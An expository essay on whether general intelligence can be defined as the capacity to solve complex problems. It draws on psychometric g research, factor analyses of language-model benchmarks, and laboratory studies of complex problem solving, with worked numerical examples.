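# General intelligence as the capacity to solve complex problems, and whether non-biological systems can have it

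## What the definition says and the three claims it contains

General intelligence is a capacity that applies to many kinds of problems, including new ones. Researchers disagree about what this capacity is, and some define it as the ability to solve complex problems. In *How Could Future AI Help Tackle Global Complex Problems?*, Anne-Marie Grisogono (2020) defines intelligence as the ability to produce effective solutions to complex problems, meaning problems "unlikely to be solved by random trial and error". Solving them therefore requires drawing "finer and finer distinctions" between combinations of relevant factors until the solver finds a solution that is good enough.

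This definition is close to ordinary usage. In *Problem-Solving and Intelligence*, Hambrick, Burgoyne and Altmann describe the ability to solve complex problems as a defining feature of what most laypeople think of as intelligence. They themselves go further and call it the essence of intelligence.

The definition also matters to arguments about machines. Computer programs now solve many problems that defeat most people, which seems to support the claim that they are intelligent. But definitions of this kind often come with an account of how intelligence arose in complex natural surroundings, and a program that has only ever dealt with data and software did not arise that way. Whether this counts against the program depends on how much of the account is part of the definition.

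### A lock with twenty switches

Grisogono's test is whether a problem is unlikely to be solved by random trial and error. A lock with twenty two-way switches has 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible arrangements. If exactly one opens the lock, a solver who tries them in any order without repeats is equally likely to succeed on any attempt, so the average is (1,048,576 + 1)/2, or about 524,000 attempts. At one attempt per second, that is about six days of continuous work. A thousand attempts would have less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, so the lock easily passes the test.

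Now suppose that each switch clicks when it reaches the right position. The solver can then settle the switches one at a time. Each settled switch halves the number of arrangements left, so after twenty switches only one arrangement remains. The solver needs about 20 steps instead of 524,000.

The example adapts one from *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), in which the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon imagined a safe with ten dials, each with a hundred settings. Opening it by blind search takes fifty billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks when it is set correctly, the average falls to five hundred, and Simon writes that the task changes from "a practically impossible one to a trivial one".

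The clicking lock is a difficult case for the definition. Someone who throws all twenty switches at random and ignores the clicks needs more than a million attempts on average, because arrangements can now repeat. The lock therefore meets the test for a complex problem, though it plainly isn't one. It might help to count listening for clicks as part of trial and error. But the definition would then depend mostly on the word "random", and Simon gives a reason to doubt that the word is enough. On his account, all human problem solving mixes trial and error with selectivity that comes from feedback and earlier experience, so there is no clean line between guessing and intelligence.

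The silent lock has a different defect, which is that it resists every other kind of search as well as it resists blind search. *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics* (2018) shows that where a failed attempt reveals only that it failed, no method can guarantee a better average than (|S| + 1)/2 attempts, with |S| the number of possible settings. A genius can therefore guarantee no better average than someone who tries settings at random without repeating any. There are no finer distinctions to draw, so Grisogono's "therefore" fails here. The problem is also very simple to describe. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) notes that a full description of any such needle-in-a-haystack problem needs only the problem's type and the needle's position, which for this lock comes to about twenty bits plus a constant.

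The lock is harder to open when its switches interact. Now it has a single gauge instead of clicks, and it opens at the gauge's highest reading. In Stuart Kauffman's NK model, each of N switches adds an amount to the reading that depends on its own position and the positions of K others. With K = 0, the solver can flip each of the twenty switches once, keep the flips that raise the reading, and be done. With K = 19, each switch's contribution depends on all the others, and *When more of the same is better* (2016) gives the average number of local peaks as 2^N/(N + 1), or about 50,000 for twenty switches. Any single flip from a peak lowers the reading, so a solver who changes one switch at a time gets stuck at the first peak reached.

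The problem becomes hard well before K = 19. *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes* (2013) reports that deciding whether the best setting scores above a given value is NP-complete once each part interacts with two or more others. In the worst case, every known method takes time that grows exponentially with the number of parts.

Grisogono treats this kind of interdependence as a defining feature of complexity. A solver cannot handle the parts of a complex problem separately, because the partial solutions interfere with each other. Simon's paper suggests a qualification, arguing that most systems in nature and society are "nearly decomposable", meaning that the links within a part are strong and the links between parts are weak. His example is a building with thick walls between rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles inside them. Each room settles to its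 own temperature within hours, almost regardless of the others, and the rooms affect one another only over days. A problem with this structure can be split approximately, for a while. Too much interaction is also a problem for the definition, since at K = 19 the readings of neighbouring settings are unrelated and the gauge gives a solver almost no useful information. Drawing distinctions is useful somewhere between the two extremes, where the parts affect one another in ways that a solver can learn.

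Even the interacting lock falls short of what psychologists of problem solving mean by a complex problem, which is one with many interdependent variables that change over time, are partly hidden and involve conflicting goals. The lock doesn't change while the solver thinks, and the solver has only one goal. Dörner and Funke (2017), in *Complex Problem Solving*, judge laboratory tasks built on on-off switches to be "remarkable but not really complex". So resistance to blind search is at best a necessary condition for complexity. Grisogono's short criterion doesn't capture this fuller sense of complexity, but her longer description does, because it includes feedback loops, hidden aspects, conflicting stakeholders and agents who adapt to whatever anyone tries.

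### Complexity, difficulty and generality

A computer that tests a million arrangements a second takes about half a second to open the same silent lock that took a person six days. The lock's difficulty, meaning how likely a given solver is to fail at it, differs between the two, and a problem can be very difficult without being complex.

Beckmann, Birney and Goode (2017), in *Beyond Psychometrics*, insist on separating complexity from difficulty. They define complexity by the demands that a task and its circumstances impose, which an analyst can work out before anyone attempts the task. They assess difficulty afterwards, from how well people did. Researchers who equate the two reason in a circle, saying that a problem is complex because people fail at it and that people fail at it because it is complex. A definition of intelligence that used "complex" to mean only "difficult" would be uninformative,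 because it would make intelligence the ability to do what less able solvers cannot.

The distinction between complexity and difficulty also partly answers a recent objection. In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) reviews six definitions and finds the complex-problem one simple and intuitive but very inexact, because what counts as complex varies between test-takers, and even more between people and machines with different hardware. Much of that variation is in difficulty. Part of the objection remains, because Dörner and Funke, who defend the concept, concede that researchers have not found the point at which a growing system stops being simple and becomes complex.

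Chen raises another problem, about breadth. Grisogono's sentence does not contain the word "general", so read literally it would include a program that ran a national power grid superbly and could do nothing else. The standard example of such a narrow capacity is Deep Blue, the chess computer, which could not even play draughts. *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, contrasts Deep Blue with the algorithms behind the Go program AlphaGo. Versions of those algorithms also mastered chess and Atari games, which made them more general, though they still could not fetch milk from a shop.

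Generality therefore comes in degrees and, according to the same page, lies more in learning than in stored knowledge. A newcomer to a town who memorises the route to each shop may be quicker on those routes than one who studies the map, but the map-reader can reach places that neither has visited. Nobody has a mature formal theory of this difference.

Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, includes breadth in a working definition of general intelligence: the capacity to acquire and use competencies "across any domain of tasks, given sufficient time and information". "Any" is probably too strong, since no human learns to play chess as well as the best programs. Changing "any domain" to "many domains, including new ones" would be enough to exclude Deep Blue without excluding every human.

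### Agents and environments

An agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. Its environment is everything outside it that it can sense or change. This division does not suit every AI system. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) gives the counterexample of programs that generate images or videos, which often have no clear environment.

It can also be hard to say where the agent stops. Chen imagines an ordinary person inside a robot of superhuman strength, speed and precision. The pair solves more problems than the person alone, yet nobody has become cleverer. Chen counts this against the definition. Grisogono partly answers the objection by separating physical assets, such as speed and sharp teeth, from the choice of how and when to use them. She calls the choosing intelligence.

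Environments differ in what they contain and in whether their contents can be listed in advance. A purely digital environment contains only data and software, and an agent in it neither senses the physical world directly nor acts on it. In an open environment, new kinds of objects, variables and interactions can appear that could not all have been listed beforehand.

The lock illustrates both. A steel lock on a real door has twenty switches, but the solver can also drill it, ring the manufacturer or find the combination on a note under the mat. A simulated lock may have only the switches. Being digital and being closed are separate properties, however. A robot arm that stacks identical boxes in a sealed room works in a physical environment that is very nearly closed. It is unclear whether a purely digital environment can be open. The obvious candidate is the internet, to which millions of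 people keep adding.

### Three claims

Discussions of intelligence and complexity tend to run together three claims that need different kinds of support:

- The definitional claim: general intelligence is the capacity to solve complex problems of many kinds.
- The origin claim: complex environments produced that capacity.
- The restriction claim: only some kinds of system can have it.

Grisogono's paper covers all three subjects within a page or two. She arrives at her definition by way of natural selection, and adds that intelligence and complexity increase each other. She then turns to artificial intelligence, which did not evolve that way and "owes its genesis to human intelligence". She thinks it reasonable to suppose that more general and less flawed designs than the human brain are possible, although she wants an AI that helps with complex problems to be "situated in the real world".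 So she accepts the definitional and origin claims and, without contradiction, rejects the restriction claim.

The definitional claim is that something is generally intelligent if and only if it can solve complex problems of many kinds. The restriction claim is that only members of some favoured group, such as living things, are generally intelligent. To derive the restriction from the definition, a critic needs a further premise, which the definition does not include, that everything able to solve such problems belongs to that group.

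The definition also sets no condition on how a system came to exist. A system that engineers assembled last week would meet the definition if it could solve complex problems. This holds even if no such system exists, because the system only has to be consistent with the definition.

The origin claim, at least in its usual form, does not imply the restriction claim either. The origin claim is that complex environments produced intelligence in animals. An objection to machine intelligence would also have to establish that nothing else could produce it, and that neither a machine's own training nor the work of makers who evolved in complex environments counts as such an origin.

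Some wordings hide these steps. *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025) quotes a definition by Nakashima on which intelligence is the ability to process information properly "in a complex environment". The environment here is where the ability operates, so the definition leaves open where the ability comes from. Hambrick and colleagues quote two older definitions that refer to organisms. Walter Bingham in 1937 defined intelligence as the ability "of an organism" to solve new problems, and Karl Duncker in 1945 held that a problem exists when "a living organism" has a goal and does not know how to reach it. Taken strictly, these definitions exclude every machine because they use the word "organism". Hambrick and colleagues' own definition of a problem, a goal that is not immediately attainable, does not mention organisms.

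A critic can avoid the whole issue by showing that a particular machine fails at complex problems. That is a finding about the machine, and its successor may do better. An objection to machines as such needs a further premise, and the premise has to concern what any general intelligence requires. Bakshi makes this an explicit condition, because human beings are the only agreed example and it is easy to mistake their peculiarities for requirements. Four scholars at the University of California San Diego, whose 2026 argument Erika Johnson summarises, likewise separate what intelligence requires from what evolution happened to give humans. The main candidates are these:

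- Intelligence needs a body, as the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued.
- A system's symbols must connect to the things they stand for, and not only to other symbols. This is the requirement of grounding.
- The capacity depends on a particular evolutionary or cultural history.
- Only living things have goals of their own, so only living things have problems to solve.
- Purely digital environments are not complex in the sense that the definition needs.
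- Computers work from possibilities that someone has fixed in advance, so they cannot cope with open environments.

One of these premises could be true even if another is false. A robot with cameras and hands would meet the requirement of having a body but not that of being alive.

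## Intelligence as dealing with complexity: psychology, 1904 to 1997

Psychologists first studied intelligence through test scores and only later included complexity in their definitions of it. In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman compared pupils' marks in classics, French, English, mathematics and music with their ability to tell musical pitches apart. Hambrick and colleagues reproduce his table, in which every pair of measures correlates positively, from .40 for pitch and music to .83 for classics and French. (A correlation of 0 means that one score doesn't help predict the other, and 1 means that it predicts the other perfectly.) The scores would have been more or less unrelated if the mind had separate faculties, such as memory and reasoning, as many psychologists then believed. Spearman concluded that each measure depends partly on a "common fundamental Function" and partly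 on an ability of its own. Psychologists now call the common part the g factor, the statistical factor that accounts for the positive correlations among people's scores on different mental tests.

A statistical factor still needs an interpretation, and other psychologists defined the ability behind the scores. William Stern, the German psychologist who introduced the formula for the intelligence quotient, defined intelligence in 1914 as "a general mental adaptability to new problems and conditions of life". Bingham's 1937 definition, the ability of an organism to solve new problems, also includes novelty but omits the conditions of life. Novelty matters in both because someone who has memorised an answer can give it without any intelligence. Neither definition requires the problem to be complex, so working out how to use an unfamiliar door handle would count as solving a new problem.

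In 1923, the Harvard psychologist Edwin Boring wrote in the *New Republic* that intelligence is what the tests test. He meant this as a starting point until research allowed a better definition. It would not work as a complete definition, because nobody could then say that a test measured intelligence badly, and any program that passed the tests would automatically count as intelligent.

Linda Gottfredson of the University of Delaware, a sociologist by training, drafted a statement on intelligence that 52 researchers signed. The *Wall Street Journal* printed it in 1994, and the journal *Intelligence* reprinted it in 1997. It describes intelligence as a very general capability that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems, comprehending complex ideas and learning quickly from experience. The longer extract that Gottfredson gives in *g Theory* adds that this capability is more than book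 learning or skill at taking tests. Comprehending complex ideas is only one item on the statement's list, but Gottfredson made complexity the main element in her own work of 1997.

### Finding a common factor

Suppose that a vocabulary test correlates .56 with an arithmetic test and .48 with a puzzle test, and that arithmetic and puzzles correlate .42. Suppose also that a single factor is the only reason why the three go together. Each test has a loading, which is its correlation with the factor. If the loadings are a for vocabulary, b for arithmetic and c for puzzles, the correlation between any two tests is the product of their loadings:

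ab = .56, ac = .48, bc = .42

Multiplying ab by ac and dividing by bc gives a² = .64, so a = .8. Then b = .56/.8 = .7 and c = .48/.8 = .6. The square of a test's loading is the share of the variation in its scores that the factor accounts for, here 64, 49 and 36 percent, or about 50 percent on average. In real human data, the general factor typically accounts for a similar share, 40 to 50 percent, according to Ilić and Gignac (2023) in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*.

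Three tests don't provide much of a check on the one-factor idea, because three equations in three unknowns usually have a solution. Adding a fourth test provides a better one. If the fourth test's loading is .5, it has to correlate .40 with vocabulary, .35 with arithmetic and .30 with puzzles. More generally, there are three ways to divide four tests into two pairs, and multiplying the correlations within the two pairs must give the same answer each way. In this example, .56 × .30, .48 × .35 and .42 × .40 all equal .168. Spearman's figures for classics, French, English and mathematics give products of .53, .52 and .47, which are close to what a single factor requires but not an exact fit.

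Many researchers report the first principal component instead, and the difference matters for the AI studies below. The component is the weighted sum of the tests that captures as much of the total variation as possible, including variation found in only one test. For the three tests above, it captures about 66 percent, while the factor captures 50. It would capture 33 percent even if the three tests were unrelated.

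Later psychologists found that some tests correlate with each other more strongly than a single factor can explain. John Carroll reanalysed more than 460 data sets and in 1993 proposed a hierarchy with g at the top, broad abilities in the middle and narrow skills at the bottom. The best-known broad abilities are fluid ability, which is reasoning about unfamiliar material, and crystallised ability, which is acquired knowledge and skill.

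### Gottfredson's evidence from jobs and everyday tasks

Gottfredson (1997) argues in *Why g Matters* that g is "essentially the ability to deal with cognitive complexity". If so, a higher g should help more on more complex tasks, and she looked for that pattern in the large literature on hiring.

Scores on mental tests correlate with performance in every kind of job. Gottfredson reports in *g, Jobs, and Life* that, after statistical corrections, the correlations for civilian jobs run from about .2 to .8, with an average near .5. The average comes from Frank Schmidt and John Hunter's 1998 review, *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology*. The review also divides jobs by complexity and gives correlations of .23 for unskilled jobs and .58 for professional and managerial ones. Squaring these correlations shows that test scores account for about 5 percent of the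 variance in performance among unskilled workers and about 34 percent among professionals and managers.

These numbers may well be too high. Researchers study workers whom employers have already screened, which narrows the range of scores, and Schmidt and Hunter corrected for this. Paul Sackett and colleagues argue in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2022) that such corrections were too large, and they lower the average to .31.

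Some independent evidence supports the direction of the pattern. Gottfredson notes that physical coordination and previous experience predict performance less well as jobs become more complex. If supervisors simply judged performance more accurately in complex jobs, every predictor ought to look better there, but only g does.

To find out what makes one job more complex than another, Gottfredson analysed the demands of jobs separately from the scores of the people doing them. She took ratings for most occupations in the American economy around 1970 and looked for common factors among the demands, as Spearman had among the marks. The largest factor was overall complexity. Jobs high on it require people to combine and analyse information from many sources, plan, advise and make decisions. People in these jobs have little supervision and constantly need to learn. Copying information or remembering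 it briefly is more weakly related to the factor. Richard Arvey separately studied 140 jobs in the petrochemical industry and found a similar leading factor of judgement and reasoning, which included dealing with unexpected situations.

Gottfredson extends the same argument to life outside work, using the National Adult Literacy Survey. In 1992, the US government gave about 26,000 adults everyday tasks involving bank forms, maps, timetables and news articles. The official report, *Adult Literacy in America* (1993), placed 21 to 23 percent of adults at the lowest of five levels, where a typical task is to add up a bank deposit slip. Only 3 or 4 percent reached the highest, where one task is to work out the cost of carpeting a room from an advertisement. All of these tasks involve short texts and easy sums, but the harder ones require a reader to match more pieces of information, draw more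 inferences and ignore more details that only seem relevant.

The survey is weaker evidence about g than the job studies because it contained no intelligence test. Gottfredson treats literacy scores as a close substitute, but this is doubtful for some of the lowest scorers. According to the official report, a quarter of those at the lowest level were immigrants who may still have been learning English.

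Gottfredson's notion of complexity is also narrower than the one used in research on complex problem solving. Reading a bus timetable takes careful processing, but the timetable doesn't change during the task, all its information is visible, and the traveller has one goal. Managing a firm involves changing conditions, hidden information and several goals. Her job evidence therefore bears on complex problems in the fuller sense, while her literacy evidence mostly bears on how much information a person can handle at once. The two abilities seem to overlap without being identical, since Hambrick and colleagues cite an average correlation of .43 between intelligence tests and simulated complex problems.

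### Circularity and rival explanations

Gottfredson sometimes writes as if complexity and g loading were the same thing, referring to the complexity "and hence g loading" of a task. If researchers measured complexity by g loading, the claim that g helps more with complex tasks would be true by definition. Beckmann and colleagues object to confusing complexity with difficulty, and nearly the same objection applies here.

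Gottfredson's best answer is the job analysis, since raters can describe what a job demands without testing anyone who does it. But the answer is only partial. The ratings combined neutral descriptions of the work with judgements of how much verbal and numerical aptitude each job needed, so some of g was already in the data. Gottfredson then compared the resulting factor with separate job descriptions that had not been used to construct it, and still found the same emphasis on analysing and combining information. Arthur Jensen, the psychologist who revived research on g, gives a cleaner example. Repeating a list of digits backwards has a higher g loading than repeating it forwards, and we can tell without looking at any scores that it requires an extra operation on the same digits.

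A deeper objection is that the correlations are real but a general ability does not cause them. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, distinguishes psychometric g, the statistical regularity, from psychological g, a single mental capacity that would explain it. Several theories include psychometric g but not psychological g.

The oldest is Godfrey Thomson's, from 1916. He assumed that the mind contains a huge number of small, independent elements and that each test draws on a random selection of them. Two tests then correlate because their selections overlap. If one test uses a fraction p of the elements and another a fraction q, their expected correlation is the square root of pq. If the vocabulary test uses 64 percent of the elements, the arithmetic test 49 percent and the puzzle test 36 percent, the expected correlations are .56, .48 and .42, as in the worked example, although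 no element is general.

Thomson's model also reproduces Gottfredson's pattern. A test that draws on more elements has a higher loading, and complex tasks plausibly draw on more of them. So even if her evidence is sound, it does not show that there is one ability for dealing with complexity.

Two newer theories reach a similar conclusion for different reasons. In mutualism theory, abilities start out separate and help one another grow. For example, reading builds vocabulary, which makes reading easier. In process overlap theory, different tests require some of the same mental processes, such as those that control attention, and g summarizes this overlap.

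Defenders of g reply that independently constructed test batteries yield g factors that correlate above .95 with each other. This shows that g isn't an accident of one battery, but it doesn't refute Thomson, because two large batteries that each drew widely on the same elements would agree just as well. Gottfredson adds that the heritability of g accounts for most of the heritability of the broad abilities beneath it. But she also holds that g depends on very many genes with tiny effects and on the brain working as a whole, with no particular location, which is quite different from a single mental engine.

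The dispute matters less for a definition of intelligence as a capacity than it does for psychology, because a person who can solve many kinds of complex problems has the capacity whether it comes from one source or many.

### A common factor among AI models

Gottfredson uses g to mean variation in general intelligence within a population, which makes the concept hard to apply to machines. Adding thirty points to everyone's score on every test doesn't change the correlations between tests, so it doesn't change g. If everyone had identical abilities, g would vanish, although they would solve as many problems as before. The g factor is evidence of how people differ in a capacity, not the capacity itself. It makes no sense to ask whether a single program has a g factor, since even a single person has only a position relative to other people.

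Researchers can, however, treat a collection of AI models as the population and benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) as the mental tests. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), an early attempt, found three factors: comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Most later studies have found one dominant factor.

Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 language models, removed near-duplicates and kept 591. They used twelve tests, mostly of mathematics, reading and specialised knowledge. Every correlation between tests was positive, averaging .73, compared with .45 to .50 in people. The general factor accounted for 66 percent of the variation in scores. They suggest some reasons why this factor was stronger than in humans. Models don't tire, so the tests can contain thousands of questions and measure very reliably. The range of tests was also narrow, with nothing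 on spatial ability.

Newer models give much the same result. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounts for 75 percent of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. Krakauer found that the first principal component captured 90 percent for 19 models on five benchmarks, though for the reason given above, that figure isn't comparable with a factor's share. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed a July 2026 leaderboard of 96 model configurations on twelve benchmarks, four of which imitate paid professional work or tasks that require tools. The largest of three factors accounted for 74.5 percent of the variation the benchmarks share.

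It is less clear what the factor is. Suppose someone scored every mobile phone of the past twenty years on its camera, storage, screen and speed. The scores would correlate strongly because newer phones are better at everything, and nobody would infer a general phone ability. Krakauer points out that AI models, unlike people, resemble phones in this respect. Companies design each model to improve on the last, train models on overlapping collections of text and tune them to do well on known benchmarks.

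Krakauer therefore removed the trend over time from each benchmark and repeated the analysis. The first component's share fell from 90 to 77 percent, so the improvement in newer models explains some of the pattern but not most of it. The share for Zhu's factor fell from 74.5 to 59.6 percent after a similar adjustment, but the margin of error on that drop includes zero.

The other possible explanation for the general factor is model size. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor is largely a stand-in for a model's scale, usually measured by its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. In Ilić and Gignac's data, scores on the general factor correlate .54 with the number of parameters. This is a good reason not to mistake the factor for a newly discovered ability, but it gives little reason to deny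 that large models are more generally capable. If a larger network makes a model better at many kinds of task, size is a cause of general ability rather than an alternative to it. Similarly, finding that animals with more neurons solve more kinds of problem would give a biologist little reason to doubt that the animals can solve them.

A single capability score also misses some differences between models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) finds that such a score predicts most benchmark results well, but cites an analysis of nearly the same data in which a second component distinguishes models that are strong at coding and weak at vision and mathematics. Anthropic's Claude models often have this profile. Zhu tested whether more than one number is needed by predicting each work-related benchmark from all the others. A simple average of the other scores accounted for 77 percent of the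 variation, and three factors accounted for 81 percent. This small gain reversed under another family of prediction methods, which fitted the data less well.

Krakauer goes further and sees growing specialisation beneath the general factor. Part of the evidence is that subtracting the first component from the five benchmarks leaves mostly negative correlations, averaging −.24. This is weak support, because when five tests have nearly equal weights in a component, subtracting it leaves remainders that must almost cancel out. If those remainders are similar in size, their average correlation will be about −.25 whatever the models are like. Krakauer also compares periods and finds that the component's share on four benchmarks falls from 92 to 64 percent, but the latest period contains only four models.

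A common factor justifies ranking models by an overall score, at least roughly. It doesn't show how capable the models are, since a set of models that are all poor could produce the same correlations as a set of excellent ones. It also can't show that any model copes with complex problems, because that depends on what the benchmarks contain. Gottfredson's account suggests testing whether benchmarks that independent raters judge more complex have higher loadings. Neither Ilić and Gignac nor Krakauer had raters judge complexity. In Ilić and Gignac's data, a composite of algebra, statistics and econometrics has the highest loading, .96, which fits the account, but Krakauer's five benchmarks, which range from school arithmetic to graduate-level science, load almost equally.

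The factor also leaves open whether the models meet Stern's requirement of novelty. Ilić and Gignac call it "artificial general ability" because they can't tell whether it reflects intelligence or achievement, meaning what a model has already learned. In 2011, after IBM's Watson program beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, the psychologist Douglas Detterman proposed that experts write a new set of intelligence tests for computers. In the stricter version of his proposal, programmers could add nothing to their programs once the tests existed. Ilić and Gignac think that language models may already meet this condition to some extent, since developers know that they shouldn't train a model on the tests used to evaluate it. But Krakauer observes that companies tune their models to known benchmarks, which is a reason to doubt this.

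## Complex problems in the laboratory, 1957 to 2018

A test score shows whether someone solved a problem but not how. In 1957, Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote a computer program, the General Problem Solver (GPS), which they hoped would handle a wide range of tasks and help explain how people handle them. *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (Newell and Simon, 1958) describes the program, and *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2* (Newell, 1963) documents a later version in detail.

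GPS started with an object, such as a logical formula, and a goal object. It compared the two and picked out a difference. It then used a table to find operators, or permitted changes, relevant to that kind of difference, and tried to apply one. If the operator did not fit the object, GPS set a subgoal of changing the object until it did, which had its own differences to reduce.

One of the manual's sample problems is to turn "R, and if not P then Q" into "Q or P, and R". The two sides of the "and" are in the wrong order, so they are swapped first. The remaining difference is between "if not P then Q" and "Q or P". One operator rewrites "if not P then Q" as "P or Q", and another swap gives "Q or P". The differences play the same role as the clicks of the twenty-switch lock.

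Differences from the goal can also mislead a solver. The manual's other type of problem is a puzzle in which missionaries and cannibals must cross a river in a small boat, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. In the usual version, with three of each and a boat for two, the solver has to bring two people back partway through, even though this increases the difference from the goal.

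The core of GPS contained no facts about logic or boats. For each class of problem, a programmer had to supply what Newell calls a task environment: the objects, the operators, the differences that mattered and the table connecting differences to operators. The core took up 4,700 words of computer memory, the logic environment another 2,100 and the river puzzle 900. The 1963 version had only these two environments in complete form. The programmer therefore did much of what we would normally call understanding the problem before the program started.

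Dörner and Funke call GPS a "special problem solver" because it could solve only well-defined problems, which have a precise goal and a clear set of permitted steps. Improving a country's schools is an ill-defined problem, since people disagree about what would count as better and nobody can list all the available measures. In *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973), Simon argued that the boundary between the two kinds of problem is vague and that AI needs no fundamentally new concepts to solve ill-defined ones. GPS was not evidence for this, because people had already structured the problems it was given.

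### Ten years as mayor of Lohhausen

In the mid-1970s, the German psychologist Dietrich Dörner and his colleagues began to study how people handle much less tidy problems. They used microworlds, which are computer simulations of a town, firm or machine that a test subject must explore and control. Their research grew into a field called complex problem solving (CPS).

The best-known microworld is Lohhausen, a small town with more than 2,000 variables. Students with no special training served as its mayor for ten simulated years over ten hours. Dörner, Heinz Kreuzig, Franz Reither and Thea Stäudel published the full study in 1983 and reported that scores on conventional IQ tests did not predict how well someone ran the town. The better mayors stayed calm under pressure and moved easily between analysing details and looking at the whole.

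If this result is right, anyone who defines intelligence as the capacity to solve complex problems cannot also trust IQ tests to measure it.

Dörner also described an "emergency reaction", in which people's thinking deteriorates when a complex system overwhelms them. They reflect less on what they are doing, act faster and take more risks. They form more sweeping hypotheses and test them less. Dörner and Funke list related failures from other studies, such as reacting directly to the latest feedback, gathering information selectively, and "thematic vagabonding", which means jumping from one topic to another without finishing any. None of these failures is a mistake in logic, so a person could make all of them and still score well on a test that presents one clear question at a time.

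The field generally accepts five attributes of a complex problem:

- Complexity in the narrow sense: the problem has many variables.
- Connectivity: the variables affect one another, so an action has side effects.
- Dynamics: the situation changes over time, sometimes without any action by the solver.
- Intransparency: the solver cannot see all the variables or their current values.
- Polytely, from the Greek for "many goals": the solver has several goals, and they may conflict.

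All five vary in degree. Tailorshop, in which participants run a shirt business for twelve simulated months, has about 20 variables, while Moro, in which they try to improve a tribe's living conditions, has about 60.

The Lohhausen finding that performance did not correlate with IQ has not held up well as a general claim. Early researchers took it as evidence of a separate ability, which Dörner called operative intelligence. But random scores would also fail to correlate with IQ, so the result means little unless the microworld measures something consistently. Süß and Kretzschmar (2018), in *Impact of Cognitive Abilities and Prior Knowledge on Complex Problem Solving Performance*, point out that one run of a simulation is like a test with a single question. And when the instructions are vague, a participant may be pursuing a different goal from the one the researchers score.

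Süß and Kretzschmar report two studies designed to avoid some of these problems. In the first, 137 Berlin school students ran Tailorshop, the simulated shirt business, twice and took a long battery of intelligence tests. Their Tailorshop results correlated .34 with reasoning but only .22 with general intelligence, a score that also included memory, speed and creativity. In the second, 152 students managed a simulated forest, and their results correlated .34 with reasoning and .33 with general intelligence. So intelligence helps, but a broad score can understate the relationship by including abilities that the task doesn't need.

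### MicroDYN: small systems with hidden rules

Other researchers dealt with unreliable scores by replacing one large simulation with many small ones. In MicroDYN, the most common test of this type, each system usually has up to three inputs and three outputs, connected by simple equations. *Taking a Closer Look* describes an item in which the test-taker coaches a handball team and must find out how three kinds of training affect motivation, throwing power and exhaustion.

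*Common Process Demands of Two Complex Dynamic Control Tasks* (Schoppek and Fischer, 2017) used a version of the task in which people have 180 seconds to explore a system and draw arrows showing what affects what. They then have 90 seconds and at most four steps to bring the outputs to target values.

Suppose that a system has inputs x and y and outputs A and B, and that both outputs start at 10. At each step:

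A becomes A + 2x

B becomes 1.1B − x + 3y

The solver sees the numbers but not the rules. A good first move is to leave both inputs at zero. A stays at 10 and B rises to 11, so B must change by itself. After another step at zero, B is 12.1 instead of 12, which suggests that it grows by 10 percent each step rather than by a fixed amount.

After a reset, the solver tries x = 1 and y = 0, which gives A = 12 and B = 10. With no input, A would have been 10 and B 11, so x adds 2 to A and subtracts 1 from B. After another reset, x = 0 and y = 1 gives A = 10 and B = 14, so y adds 3 to B and doesn't change A. If the solver had started by setting both inputs to 1, the result would have been A = 12 and B = 13, and the solver couldn't have told which input caused which change.

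Psychologists call this strategy VOTAT, for "vary one thing at a time". Beckmann and colleagues prefer "vary one or none at a time". In the example, B starts and ends at 10 when x = 1, because its own growth cancels the effect of x. A solver who skipped the trial at zero would wrongly conclude that x has no effect on B and that y adds 4.

Now the solver has to reach A = 20 and B = 10 from the starting values, which it can do in one step. The first rule gives 10 + 2x = 20, so x = 5. The second gives 11 − 5 + 3y = 10, so y = 4/3. To hold the outputs there, the solver must set x = 0 and y = −1/3 at every later step. If the system doesn't allow negative inputs, the solver can only hold B down by raising x, which pushes A above its target.

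### What a correlation of .433 means

Stadler, Becker and colleagues (2015), in *Complex problem solving and intelligence*, combined the results of 47 studies, with 60 independent samples and 13,740 participants. The average correlation between CPS performance and intelligence was .433, which means that each accounts for about 19 percent of the variation in the other. The correlation is clearly above the zero that the Lohhausen study had suggested, but well below 1.

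The correlation varied significantly with the kind of complex problem but not with the kind of intelligence measure. Süß and Kretzschmar give it as .58 for small systems like MicroDYN and .34 for realistic microworlds. This is the opposite of what Gottfredson's account seems to predict, since she argues that g, the common factor in mental tests, matters more as tasks become more complex. One possible explanation is that realistic scenarios also draw on knowledge, so a less able reasoner who knows about business can do well. Another is measurement error.

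A test's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that isn't random error. This error weakens the observed correlation between two tests, and the standard correction divides that correlation by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. Unless a source is named, the reliabilities in the next two paragraphs are assumed for illustration.

If the intelligence tests have a reliability of .90 and the CPS scores .80, correcting for measurement error raises the average correlation from .433 to .433/√(.90 × .80), or .51. If the reliability of the CPS scores is only .50, the corrected correlation is .65. For it to reach 1, the CPS scores would need a reliability of about .21, so nearly four-fifths of the variation in them would have to be noise. Measurement error could therefore make the two capacities look more distinct than they are, but it probably can't account for all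 of the difference between them.

The same calculation can be applied to the gap between small and realistic systems. With reliabilities of .90 and .80, the correlation of .58 for small systems rises to .68. For the .34 for realistic microworlds to rise as high, their reliability would have to be as low as about .27. Süß and Kretzschmar report that performance on a realistic microworld in Berlin correlated .49 with performance a year later, which suggests that such scores can be more reliable than that. With a reliability of .49, the .34 rises only to .51. Measurement error probably explains part of the gap, and knowledge or some other difference between the tasks explains the rest.

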